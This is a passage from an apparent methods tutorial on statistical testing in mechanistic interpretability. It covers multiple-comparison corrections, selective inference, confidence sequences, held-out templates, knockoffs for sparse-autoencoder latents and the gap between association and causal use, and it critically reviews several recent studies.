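Either correction has to cover every test the researcher ran. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of circuits for sycophancy and lying, applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all 18 combinations of six models and three interventions. Fourteen remained significant at the 5% level. Dropping the other four before the correction would have loosened the limits for the rest.

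When many tests are strongly correlated, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary. Wessel used a permutation test that adapts to the correlation. Each pair of prompts gives every head a score, and under the null hypothesis the signs of a pair's scores are arbitrary. The test randomly flips each pair's signs, recomputes every head's average and records the largest. After 5,000 rounds, a head counts as significant if its real average exceeds a threshold, the 95th percentile of these maxima. The same flip applies to every head, which preserves the correlations between heads. If all 208 heads in Gemma 2-2B had identical scores, the threshold would be that of a single test. The drawback is that a few heads with very noisy scores can set the threshold for all the others.

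Correcting for the number of components searched cannot fix a badly chosen comparison. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched 14 models for attention heads that affect moral judgments, such as whether "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" continues with "justified" or "wrong". They copied each head's output between two versions of a prompt and compared the effect on moral prompts with the effect on neutral prompts, such as ones about the weather. In one small Llama model, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral prompts, even after correction for the number of heads. But the average effect across all heads was also 2.25 times as large on the moral prompts. When the comparison prompts called for other kinds of judgment and also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03. The 442 differences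 were therefore probably not due to chance, but they did not identify heads specific to moral judgment.

### Conditioning on the selection

Sometimes there are no fresh data for testing a hypothesis. For example, a saliency map scores how strongly each part of one input influences a network's output. If the input is a patient's brain scan, a doctor may want to know whether the highlighted region is abnormal in that scan, and another patient's scan can't be used to test this. Selective inference uses the same data to choose the hypothesis and to test it, but computes the p-value conditional on that hypothesis having been chosen.

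Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, developed such a test for image networks:

1. Run the network on the scan and take the region where the saliency map exceeds a threshold.
2. Compute z, the region's average brightness in this scan minus its average brightness in a reference scan of a healthy brain.
3. Vary z while holding the rest of the data fixed, and find every value at which the network would highlight exactly the same region.
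4. Among those values only, compute the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two scans differ only by noise.

Step 3 is feasible because many image networks consist of piecewise linear operations. As z varies, each pixel's saliency follows a series of straight segments, so a program can solve for the values of z at which the region changes instead of trying values one by one.

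Suppose z is 2.2 standard errors. A naive test, which treats the region as chosen in advance, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.028. But if the network highlights this region only when z exceeds 1.5, the test must account for that selection. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.5 with probability 0.067 and 2.2 with probability 0.014, so the selective p-value is 0.014/0.067, or about 0.21, which makes a difference of 2.2 unremarkable for a region selected this way.

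In Miwa and colleagues' example, a scan without a tumour had a naive p-value of 0.00 and a selective p-value of 0.43. For a scan with a tumour, both rounded to 0.00. In simulations without any signal, the selective test kept its false positive rate at 5% and the naive test did not. The Bonferroni correction also controlled the false positive rate, but it had the least power because it corrects for every possible region, and an image with 256 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ of them. A naive p-value would need to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁹ to be significant after that correction.

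Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference*, extended the method to networks that take a graph as input. Their example uses electrical recordings from 28 sensors on the scalp during the second after a person sees an image. They cut each sensor's recording into ten time windows, treated the 280 pieces as nodes, and linked neighbours in space and time. The null hypothesis is that the true signal has the same average in high-saliency and low-saliency nodes. In a recording from a condition known to produce little or no brain response, the naive p-value was misleadingly small, while the selective p-value was large.

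Both tests check whether a region of the input, the scan or the recording, carries signal, and they use the network only to pick the region. Nishino and colleagues point out that their guarantee requires no assumption about how the network was trained, so a badly trained network would yield equally valid p-values. The p-value could also be tiny for a region that the network highlights but does not need. To learn whether the network uses the region, a researcher would have to alter the region and see whether the output changes.

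The methods also assume normally distributed noise whose covariance is known or estimated from separate data. In simulations by Nishino and colleagues, the error rate stayed close to its target under moderate departures from normality. Larger networks also take more computing time because they have more linear segments to check. In *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference*, Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2023) keep upper and lower bounds on the p-value during the search, so the program can stop as soon as both lie on the same side of α.

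Shiraishi and colleagues list three weaknesses of sample splitting: it loses power, it needs independent and identically distributed data, and it cannot assess a single instance. For most claims about components, only the loss of power is a serious concern, and generating more prompts usually solves it. Selective inference would require an exact description of every dataset that would have led the search to the same component, which doesn't exist if the search included a researcher's hunches.

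### Intervals that survive repeated looks

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, gives confidence intervals for claims about components. It estimates θ = E[Y(X, I)], the average of a score Y between 0 and 1 over the stated prompts X and interventions I. For a recovery score with a fixed circuit, the intervention stays the same and only the prompt varies. With confidence 1 − δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ε after ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs. For one component, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is the 738 runs computed earlier. To cover all 144 heads, Bonferroni replaces δ = 0.05 with 0.05/144, which raises the requirement to 1,732 runs per head, or about 249,000 in all. The probability that all 144 intervals contain their true averages is then at least 95%, so the researcher can pick the head with the highest score and report its interval. The number of runs per candidate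 grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a million candidates would need only 3,501 runs each.

These figures assume that the researcher fixes n in advance. A confidence sequence removes that condition. It gives an interval after each run, and with probability at least 1 − δ all the intervals contain θ, so the researcher can check the result after every run and stop at any time. The simplest construction gives the n-th interval an error allowance of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These allowances add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The margin after n runs is √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)), which reaches 0.05 after 4,172 runs, more than five times as many as a fixed sample needs. With a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, each head needs about 5,260 runs.

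Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when the scores vary little, because it allows for scores scattered between 0 and 1. Betting sequences adapt to the scores that actually occur. For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets on whether the scores will lie above or below m. After n runs the capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m)),

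where each stake λ depends only on earlier results. If m is the true average, every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. At 95% confidence, the researcher rules out every m for which the capital reaches 20, and the interval consists of the values that remain.

If a circuit scores 1 on every run, a gambler who stakes 0.5 against an average of 0.9 increases their capital by 5% per run and passes 20 after 62 runs. Asiaee's rule starts with a stake of zero and raises it as evidence accumulates, up to a limit of 0.5. When the simplified network was identical to the original, this rule certified agreement of at least 0.90 after 64 runs, compared with 889 for the Hoeffding sequence.

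A researcher who spots a failure may want to sample more interventions like it. Asiaee allows this by mixing such draws with draws from the stated distribution and then reweighting. Suppose 10% of the stated interventions are troublesome, and the two networks disagree on half of those and agree on the rest of the interventions. The true disagreement rate is 5%. If 30% of the draws come only from the troublesome group and 70% from the stated distribution, that group makes up 37% of the sample and the raw disagreement rate is 18.5%. Weighting each run in that group by 0.10/0.37 restores the average to 5%.

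In Asiaee's tests on the digit-recognition network, this adaptive sampling brought little benefit. Certifying a borderline case took a median of 1,217 runs with ordinary random sampling and 1,708 or 3,800 with two adaptive rules. Showing that a poor simplification fell below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary sampling and 118 or 201 with the adaptive rules. Each median comes from only five repetitions.

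### Certified circuits in GPT-2 small

Asiaee applied the method to the recovery scores of five circuits for the indirect object task, patching each circuit's clean activations into corrupted prompts.

| Heads in the circuit | Runs to certify at least 0.90 | Runs to certify at least 0.95 | Estimated recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110 | 840 | 0.964 |
| 7 | 118 | 1,545 | 0.959 |
| 9 | 104 | 413 | 0.970 |
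| 11 | 104 | 369 | 0.971 |
| 13 | 102 | 357 | 0.972 |

The run counts are for betting sequences. With Hoeffding sequences, it took 1,875 runs to certify 0.90 for the 13-head circuit, and the 3-head circuit was not certified at that level within the budget of 2,000 runs.

The certificate at 0.90 hardly distinguishes the circuits, since three name mover heads reach it almost as quickly as a circuit with four times as many heads. The other heads may still matter, because the outputs copied from the clean run already contain whatever earlier heads contributed to them. Restoring the last stage of a computation can therefore restore nearly all of its result. The 95% confidence level also applies to each circuit separately. For all five claims to hold jointly at that level, the gambler's capital would have to reach 100 instead of 20, which takes roughly 50% more runs.

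To check the intervals, Asiaee repeated the procedure 500 times in each setting and counted how often the interval contained the true value. In the peeking setting, a program checked the interval after every ten runs and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen in advance. The results for betting sequences were as follows.

| Stated confidence | Ordinary sampling | Adaptive sampling | Peeking |
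|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 93.0% |

The paper's main text summarises these figures as a range from 0.930 to 1.000. The lowest is for a 90% interval, not a 95% one, so every setting met its target. The Hoeffding sequences contained the true value every time, a sign of how much wider they are than necessary. All of these checks used the digit network rather than GPT-2.

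The guarantee also assumes independent draws. If the prompts come from templates, betting on every prompt would count the same evidence repeatedly, so the gambler should bet once per template, on the template's average. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops tests that remain valid under peeking when data come in such clusters. Their p-values are p = min(1, 1/E), where E is an e-value like the gambler's capital, so a capital of 20 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

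### A complete test

Suppose a researcher suspects that a few SAE latents help GPT-2 small complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Here is one way to test them:

1. **Build the features.** Train the SAE on ordinary text that contains none of the task's templates, then freeze it.
2. **Choose the candidates.** Write 40 templates and assign 20 of them at random to this step. Search all the latents on prompts from those 20 in any way at all, and keep five.
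3. **Fix the test.** Write down the ablation (replacing the latent's activation with its average), the score (the logit difference) and the smallest effect worth reporting, say 0.36, a tenth of the intact network's average. For each candidate, name a control latent that is active about as often and whose ablation changes the activations by about as much.
4. **Run it once.** Generate 50 prompts from each of the other 20 templates. For each template, average the drop in score from ablating the candidate, and subtract the average drop from ablating its control. The template favours the candidate if the result exceeds 0.36.
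5. **Count the templates.** Under the null hypothesis, at most half of all such templates would favour the candidate.

Suppose 17 of the 20 templates favour one candidate. The sign test gives the probability of 17 or more heads in 20 fair coin tosses:

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 1,351 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.0013.

Multiplying by five for the five candidates gives 0.0064. The thousands of latents searched in step 2 do not enter the calculation because that search did not use the test prompts.

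Holding out whole templates is the most demanding part of the design and probably the most useful. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) searched for circuits in each template separately and found that the same model used different circuits for different templates of one task. The paper also notes that there is no practical limit to the number of possible templates, so even this test supports claims only about templates written in the same way as the 40.

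With five candidates, each must reach p ≤ 0.01, so it must have the required effect on at least 16 of the 20 test templates. A latent that has that effect on 80% of all templates would pass 63% of the time. With 40 test templates, it would need the effect on at least 28 and would pass 96% of the time.

A researcher could instead rank each candidate against many random controls, but the number of controls limits how small the p-value can be. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) tested sets of attention heads in a model that processes images and text. It compared them with 20 random sets, matched by layer and, in a second version, also by how much the heads attended to the image. The smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048, which would not survive a Bonferroni correction for even two tests. For two settings, the study drew 250 random sets, which lowered the minimum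 to 0.004. Testing five candidates at the 0.01 level would require at least 99 controls for each.

### Counting prompts instead of templates

The sign test should treat the 20 test templates as its observations, not the 1,000 prompts they supply. Suppose another candidate beats its control on 11 of the 20 templates, about what chance would produce. The sign test on templates gives p = 0.41. Now suppose the candidate wins on 90% of the prompts in each favourable template and 10% in each unfavourable one. Then 11 × 45 + 9 × 5 = 540 of the 1,000 prompts favour it, and a sign test on the prompts gives p ≈ 0.006, or 0.03 after multiplying by five. If exactly half of all possible templates favour the candidate, the test on prompts will reject at the 0.01 level about 35% of the time.

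Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

Here n is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. In the example, ρ is 0.64 and n is 50, so the design effect is about 32, and the 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 31 independent ones.

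*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), quoted in *GYROval*, recommends averaging within each question first, the same remedy as for templates. Another option is to adjust the standard error for clustering, but the formulas need many clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, and false positive rates of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters. The sign test on templates avoids this problem because it is exact for any number of templates.

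Paraphrases and repeated samples cause the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used an evaluation with 195 rows from only 75 distinct prompts. If the rows from each prompt agreed perfectly, treating all 195 as independent would shrink the standard error by a factor of about 1.6, so an effect 1.25 standard errors from zero would appear to be two standard errors from zero.

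### How new are the test prompts in recent studies?

Several 2026 studies choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another, but they differ greatly in how separate the two sets are. At one extreme, Li and colleagues used separate batches of 48 and 96 rows to choose and evaluate heads that respond to counts of symbols. In three of their four arrangements of the symbols, all prompts with the same counts are identical, so the two batches contain the same text. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give a confidence interval over prompts only for the fourth, random arrangement.

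Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, selected and tested attention heads on separate examples that shared one template. Each prompt gave GPT-2 small four words and then repeated the first three, and the task was to predict the fourth. Huang ranked all 144 heads on 100 examples and tested the top five on another 100. Ablating one of these five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.03 for random sets of five heads and 0.05 for random sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the chosen heads, so p = 1/1,001. Rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.97, but because the template was the same, this is little evidence about other ways of posing the task.

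Huang then asked whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The comparison with random heads gave p = 0.078. Huang committed to a single rerun with 500 examples instead of collecting data until p fell below 0.05. The rerun gave p = 0.274, and Huang concluded that the evidence for specificity was not robust.

The same study found an error that sample splitting could not detect. An existing program for ablating heads set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had already mixed the heads. None of the five heads it ranked highest were in the correct top five. The same error would occur on fresh prompts, so the program's results would still replicate.

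Liga and colleagues separated selection from testing more fully. They chose ten heads in each model using 73 moral pairs of prompts, then wrote new pairs and set down their hypotheses and analyses before running any model on those pairs. Five annotators, who had seen no model output, decided which of the new pairs counted as moral, and 227 pairs remained. On the original data, the ten heads' share of the total effect was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large on moral pairs as on neutral ones in 13 of the 14 models. On the new pairs, the ratio was 1.19. Part of the drop came from better-matched neutral prompts rather than from removing the selection bias, and the study does not separate the two.

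The more informative comparison was with other judgments, such as whether an action is rude or unwise. Across the models, the heads' share on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on these pairs, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 0.90. Liga and colleagues used 97.5% intervals, a Bonferroni correction for their two main hypotheses. They had decided beforehand that an interval within 0.8 to 1.25 would count as no meaningful specificity, so the result is evidence of similarity and not just a failure to find a difference.

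They also describe a check for a bias that splitting the sample does not remove. Heads chosen on moral pairs may slightly favour other moral pairs only because any two sets of prompts spread their effects over the heads differently. The check is to choose heads on the non-moral judgments by the same rule and measure how strongly those heads favour non-moral pairs. Only a stronger preference than this among the heads chosen on moral pairs would point to moral content.

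Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, held out whole kinds of prompt. They studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B" or an irrelevant fact about B. In three models, resetting eight heads to the outputs they had without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of held-out answer changes, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. They also left one type of hint out of the search, and the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the changes that type caused in the two models tested.

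Gupta and colleagues report that in the Llama model, two in ten of the held-out changes had also been used to select the heads. This overlap matters little here. Even if the eight heads reversed every reused change, an overall rate of 69% would mean they reversed at least 61% of the new ones.

Gupta and colleagues also report which of the rules they set in advance their results failed to meet. One experiment swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between two training stages of a model, and the rule required the swap to have more than twice the effect of the strongest control. One model failed this test because some of the random control sets included an important layer. Gupta and colleagues then wrote a new rule that excluded such layers and drew 20 new control sets for each of the two models, all of which stayed below the limit. They wrote the new rule after seeing the old result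 on the same items, so the second comparison is weaker evidence than a first success would have been. The paper reports both comparisons, so readers can judge this for themselves.

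## Does a significant feature score show that the network uses the feature?

A search can control its error rate and still test only for association, when the question is whether the network uses the feature. Suppose an SAE latent is active on favourable film reviews and inactive on hostile ones. This is evidence that its activation is associated with sentiment. Later layers may still not use the latent, or may get the sentiment from elsewhere, so the network would produce the same text without it. To get evidence of use, researchers have to change the latent and find that the network's behaviour changes. They usually find latents by association, which requires only recorded activations, and then steer or ablate them as if they had already shown use.

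### Model-X knockoffs

Some tests of association are very careful about false positives. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, introduced Model-X knockoffs, synthetic variables that act as controls for real ones. For p latents and a label Y, the researcher makes a knockoff of each latent so that two conditions hold:

1. Exchanging any of the latents with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2p columns unchanged.
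2. Given the real latents, the knockoffs carry no information about the label. Making them without looking at the labels ensures this.

The researcher then fits a model that predicts the label from all 2p columns. The score of latent j, Wⱼ, is the absolute weight on the latent minus the absolute weight on its knockoff.

If a latent adds nothing about the label to what the other latents provide, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. This is the exchangeability argument again, with a swap in place of a shuffle. Useless latents therefore land above a threshold t about as often as they land below −t, so the number below −t gives an estimate of the false positives above t. The method selects every latent with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

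(1 + number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target false discovery rate. Suppose q is 0.1, and that 20 latents score above 0.3 and one scores below −0.3. The ratio is 2/20, or 0.1, so the method can select the 20. If lowering t to 0.2 gives 25 latents above and three below, the ratio is 4/25, or 0.16, which is too high. Because of the added one, a search with q = 0.1 selects at least ten latents or none.

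Candès and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the distribution of the inputs, but nothing about how the label depends on them. Shah and Peters proved that a useful test needs some assumption, and assuming a known input distribution is a fairly good choice for SAE latents. Unlabelled text is plentiful, so a researcher can study the distribution of the latents on far more sentences than anyone has labelled.

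### The search for sentiment latents

Enkhbayar (2025) applied the method to Pythia-70M in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*. The sparse autoencoder for one of the network's layers had 32,768 latents, and the data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active latents, made a knockoff of each, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected 129 latents, all with scores of at least 0.158.

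The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored below −0.158, because 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 is 10.1%. If the knockoffs were good, 129 against at most 11 is strong evidence that many of the selected latents carry information about sentiment.

Two other figures in the paper are weaker evidence of genuine signal, though Enkhbayar treats both as signs of it. The average score of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute score of the rest, and the two groups' averages were 1.79 pooled standard deviations apart. Sorting any list of numbers and cutting it produces two separated groups. If the list were normally distributed noise, the average of the top quarter would be about 2 times the average absolute value of the rest, and the groups' averages would be about 2.7 pooled standard deviations apart. The reported gap is smaller than that, so it is no evidence of signal.

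Enkhbayar also writes that a researcher could report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. But the false discovery rate is an average, so the share of false discoveries in any one list can be higher. The paper concludes that the other 383 latents are noise, but the result doesn't show this, because a latent can miss the threshold when the test lacks power. The paper also describes the latents with strongly negative scores as misleading, but some scores like these are expected by chance, and the method uses them to estimate the number of false positives. Enkhbayar used one random seed, but knockoffs are random, so a second draw would probably produce a somewhat different list.

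### The null hypothesis leaves out the network's output

For each latent, the null hypothesis is that it carries no information about the dataset's label beyond what the other 511 latents carry. The test doesn't use the network's output, so deleting every layer of Pythia-70M after the one Enkhbayar studied would ruin the network's predictions but leave the test results unchanged. Those later layers might not use the selected latents at all. The latents might not even depend on training, since probes could predict sentiment from a BERT with random weights.

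The method tests what each latent adds beyond the other 511, so a selected latent may be a proxy for one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out. Two latents that nearly duplicate each other, like the two thermometers, add little to each other, so the method may select neither even if the network relies on both.

Enkhbayar says in the paper's limitations that association "does not necessarily imply causal importance" and suggests adding interventions. Elsewhere the paper describes the selected latents as "real" and as genuine computational patterns, but rejecting this null hypothesis cannot support those descriptions.

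### The Gaussian approximation

Enkhbayar's knockoffs match the averages and covariances of the latents and treat their joint distribution as normal. For a single latent x with mean 0 and variance 1, the construction is

knockoff = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²) · u,

where u is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution and s sets how different the knockoff is from the original. With s = 0 the knockoff is an exact copy. As *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) points out, copies satisfy the exchange condition perfectly, but every score is then zero and the method finds nothing. With s = 1 the knockoff is a new, independent draw.

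SAE latents are far from normally distributed. One of the highest-scoring latents, number 26371, was active on only 5.2% of inputs and exactly zero on the rest. Its knockoff has noise in every row and is almost never exactly zero, so counting zeros is enough to tell the two columns apart. Swapping them therefore changes the joint distribution, and the finite-sample guarantee no longer applies. The paper's abstract discloses the Gaussian approximation, but its list of contributions includes the claim that the method assumes no normality.

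The error rate can stay within its target even when the guarantee fails. *Deep Knockoffs* (2018) tested Gaussian knockoffs on several kinds of data with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The knockoffs controlled the rate for a mixture of normal distributions and for simulated genetic data, but failed "quite spectacularly" in two other cases. In the first, the variables had heavy tails, so extreme values were common. In the second, 30 of 100 variables, chosen afresh for each row, shared one random value and the other 70 were zero. Any two variables had a correlation of only 0.29 but were strongly dependent, since they were always equal when both were active. Gaussian knockoffs reproduce the correlation but miss the rest of the dependence, which probably lets a useless variable predict better than its knockoff. Latents that are mostly zero and tend to be active together resemble this second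 case more than the cases where the method worked.

*Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) proves that the false discovery rate rises in proportion to the error in modelling each variable's distribution given the others. Part of Enkhbayar's error comes from estimating the covariances on the same 4,096 sentences. In the simulations in *ARK* (2023), the false discovery rate stayed under control at various sample sizes when the knockoff distribution was estimated on the test data. More data reduce the estimation error, but not the error from treating sparse latents as normally distributed.

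To check whether the approximation matters, a researcher can use a test described in *Deep Knockoffs*, which keeps the real variables and replaces the labels with artificial ones generated by a known rule. For Enkhbayar's data, the rule might use 50 chosen latents. Running the method on many sets of artificial labels would show what share of its selections fell outside those 50. Enkhbayar reports no such check, so the 10% is a target rather than a measured error rate.

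### Why choosing latents by activity is harmless

Enkhbayar selected 512 of 32,768 latents and then tested them on the same sentences used for the selection, which looks like double dipping. Whether such a filter does harm depends on what information it uses. In a study of gene data, *Filtering, FDR and power*, van Iterson, Boer and Menezes (2010) show that a filter biases the later multiple-testing correction if it removes true null hypotheses unevenly across the range of p-values.

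Suppose no latent had anything to do with sentiment, and a researcher kept the 512 of 32,768 latents whose activations differed most between positive and negative reviews. Their p-values would all be below about 512/32,768, or 0.016. All 512 would then be significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for 512 tests at the 5% level.

Enkhbayar instead ranked latents by their average absolute activation, which does not depend on the labels. Shuffling the labels would leave the same 512 latents on the list, so matching the labels by chance does not help a useless latent get selected. The filter therefore does not bias the conclusion, but it removes latents that rarely activate, some of which may be strongly related to sentiment. The finding that a quarter of the latents passed applies only to the most active 1.6% of the SAE's latents.

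### Why observed activations do not settle the effect of an intervention

Replacing the dataset's label with the network's own output would improve the test by making it about the network's behaviour, but the test would still rely on observing activations rather than changing them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such evidence does not in general determine what an intervention will do.

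Their estimand is the intervention's first-order effect. Let F(x) be the network's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, when the activation at some layer is x. The gradient ∇F(x) is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each coordinate of x. If an intervention adds Δ(x) to the activation, its first-order effect is

α = E[Δ(x) · ∇F(x)],

the edit multiplied by the gradient and averaged over prompts. This is close to the real effect when the edit is small.

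The proof constructs a second network that gives the same data. In the simplest case, a researcher observes two prompts, with activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3. The function F(a, b) = a fits these observations, and so does F(a, b) = a + tb for any number t, because b is zero both times. If the researcher then steers the network by adding 1 to b, the output changes by t, which no calculation on the two observations can determine.

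The same argument works in general. Let x₁ be one observed activation and v a direction perpendicular to every difference between observed activations. Adding t · v · (x − x₁) to F leaves the output on every prompt unchanged, because this term is zero at every observed activation. All correlations, probe weights, p-values and knockoff scores therefore stay the same. But the effect of adding v to the activation changes by t times the squared length of v. The same happens for any edit whose average has some component outside the directions in which the observed activations vary.

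The theorem allows any smooth response function to which one can add a linear term. Knowing more about the possible functions might rule some of them out, but a correlation or a knockoff score uses no such knowledge. The argument also fails when the observed activations vary in every direction, because no perpendicular v then exists. Guo and colleagues compare prompts with the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most 11. Each group varies in at most 10 directions, while GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed directions. Pooling thousands of prompts reduces this problem, but Guo and colleagues found that a probe fitted to pooled prompts mostly measured differences between answers and prompt lengths.

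Even with more variation, an association between a feature and the output would not show that the network uses the feature. The table gives three small examples from the paper. The "slope" column gives the effect predicted by fitting a line to observed activations and outputs, as a linear probe does. The last column gives the exact effect of the full edit.

| Observed activations | Output | Edit | Slope | Gradient | Actual effect |
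|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two coordinates that are always equal | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the output curves between the observed values, so the line does not capture its steepness at those values. In the second, the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly but has no influence on it, as in the thermometer problem. In the third, the size of the edit varies with the network's sensitivity to it. Guo and colleagues prove that these three kinds of discrepancy add up exactly to the difference between the slope's prediction and the gradient's. The slope's prediction is correct in the third row, so the gradient is not always the better guide to a large edit.

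The researcher can still determine the effect because they have the network. They can compute its gradients with one backward pass per prompt, or make the edit and measure the result.

### Predicting ablations in four language models

Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on GPT-2, two Gemma models and a Llama model, using eleven tasks, including naming capitals, arithmetic and the indirect object task. They randomly divided 8,828 prompts into a selection set of 7,063 and an evaluation set, which had 1,755 prompts after they removed ten that also appeared in the selection set. The two sets share templates, so the split does not guard against results that depend on quirks of those templates.

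They selected latents on the first set using a measure of association that accounts for correlations between latents, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. On the second set, they ablated each selected latent alone and checked whether the log-probability of the right answer rose or fell as predicted.

| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
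| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe figures look worse than guessing because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as a wrong sign. The probe uses only the activation at the last token, so it predicts no change if a latent is inactive there, even though the ablation acts at every token except the first. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, latents that are inactive at the last token account for nearly all of the 29% to 37% of cases where the gradient predicted a noticeable effect and the probe predicted almost none.

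Averaging the activations over all tokens gives a fairer probe. This probe's predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's for 16% to 54% of the latents, depending on the model and the kind of average, and were typically 3 to 18 times as large as the gradient's. The gradient therefore does have an advantage, but a smaller one than the table suggests.

Gradients can also be inaccurate for large steering edits. They matched the measured effects of small edits almost perfectly, but this is mostly expected because a gradient is defined by the effect of very small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed latents by five times their maximum observed activation, the effect predicted from the gradient was off by more than half its own size for most of the latents they had selected by association.

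A latent's rank for association can be a poor guide to its effect, as one prompt shows. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that ranked first for association changed this to 0.353. Ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient-based selection to have done better, so it doesn't show how often rank and effect differ this much.

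A broader comparison is more favourable to association. Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten latents by several rules and ablated each set on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation or by probe weight in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by Guo and colleagues' own measure of association in 23 of the 28, but the interval for the average difference included zero. A good measure of association may therefore be nearly as useful as the gradient for finding influential latents, even though it cannot be used to predict what each one does.

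Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar separation for a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B will answer "True" or "False" when told to deceive. They ranked SAE latents by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and again by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly each one affected the answer. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared on both lists. Ablating latents that appeared on both reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Ablating latents that ranked high only for alignment with the probe reversed 6%, and ablating random latents reversed 1%.

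When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%. Their order was the same as in the headline numbers, but the gap was much narrower. Ablating latents aligned only with the probe still reversed many more answers than ablating random ones, so the probe's direction gave some information about which latents the network uses.

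### From enriched features to ablation

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a strong association leads to evidence of use. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They divided 1,200 passages of Wikipedia text into three parts that contain different articles:

1. They used 60% to train the SAEs.
2. They used 20% to give each feature a concept, the next token that was most enriched when the feature was active. An enrichment of 4 means that the token comes next four times as often as usual.
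3. They used the last 20% to ablate the features and measure the effects.

The separation matters because a single article can account for many of the chosen features. In the second part, "send" occurred 140 times as the end of the name "Townsend", all in one article, and 118 of the 600 features chosen for testing had "send" as their concept. The researchers could not test those features because "send" never occurred in the third part. If they had found and tested features on the same text, that article could have supplied about a fifth of their results.

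The researchers first checked that enrichment was not too easy to achieve. They scored four useless candidates per layer, such as a random direction and a feature with its coordinates scrambled. All 16 scored 1.2 or less, well below the required enrichment of 4, so this was an easy test of the threshold, as the researchers acknowledge.

They then took the 150 most enriched features from each layer. For a feature with the concept "York", say, ablation should harm the network's predictions more where "York" comes next than elsewhere. The score was

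S = (rise in loss at the concept − rise in loss elsewhere) / standard error.

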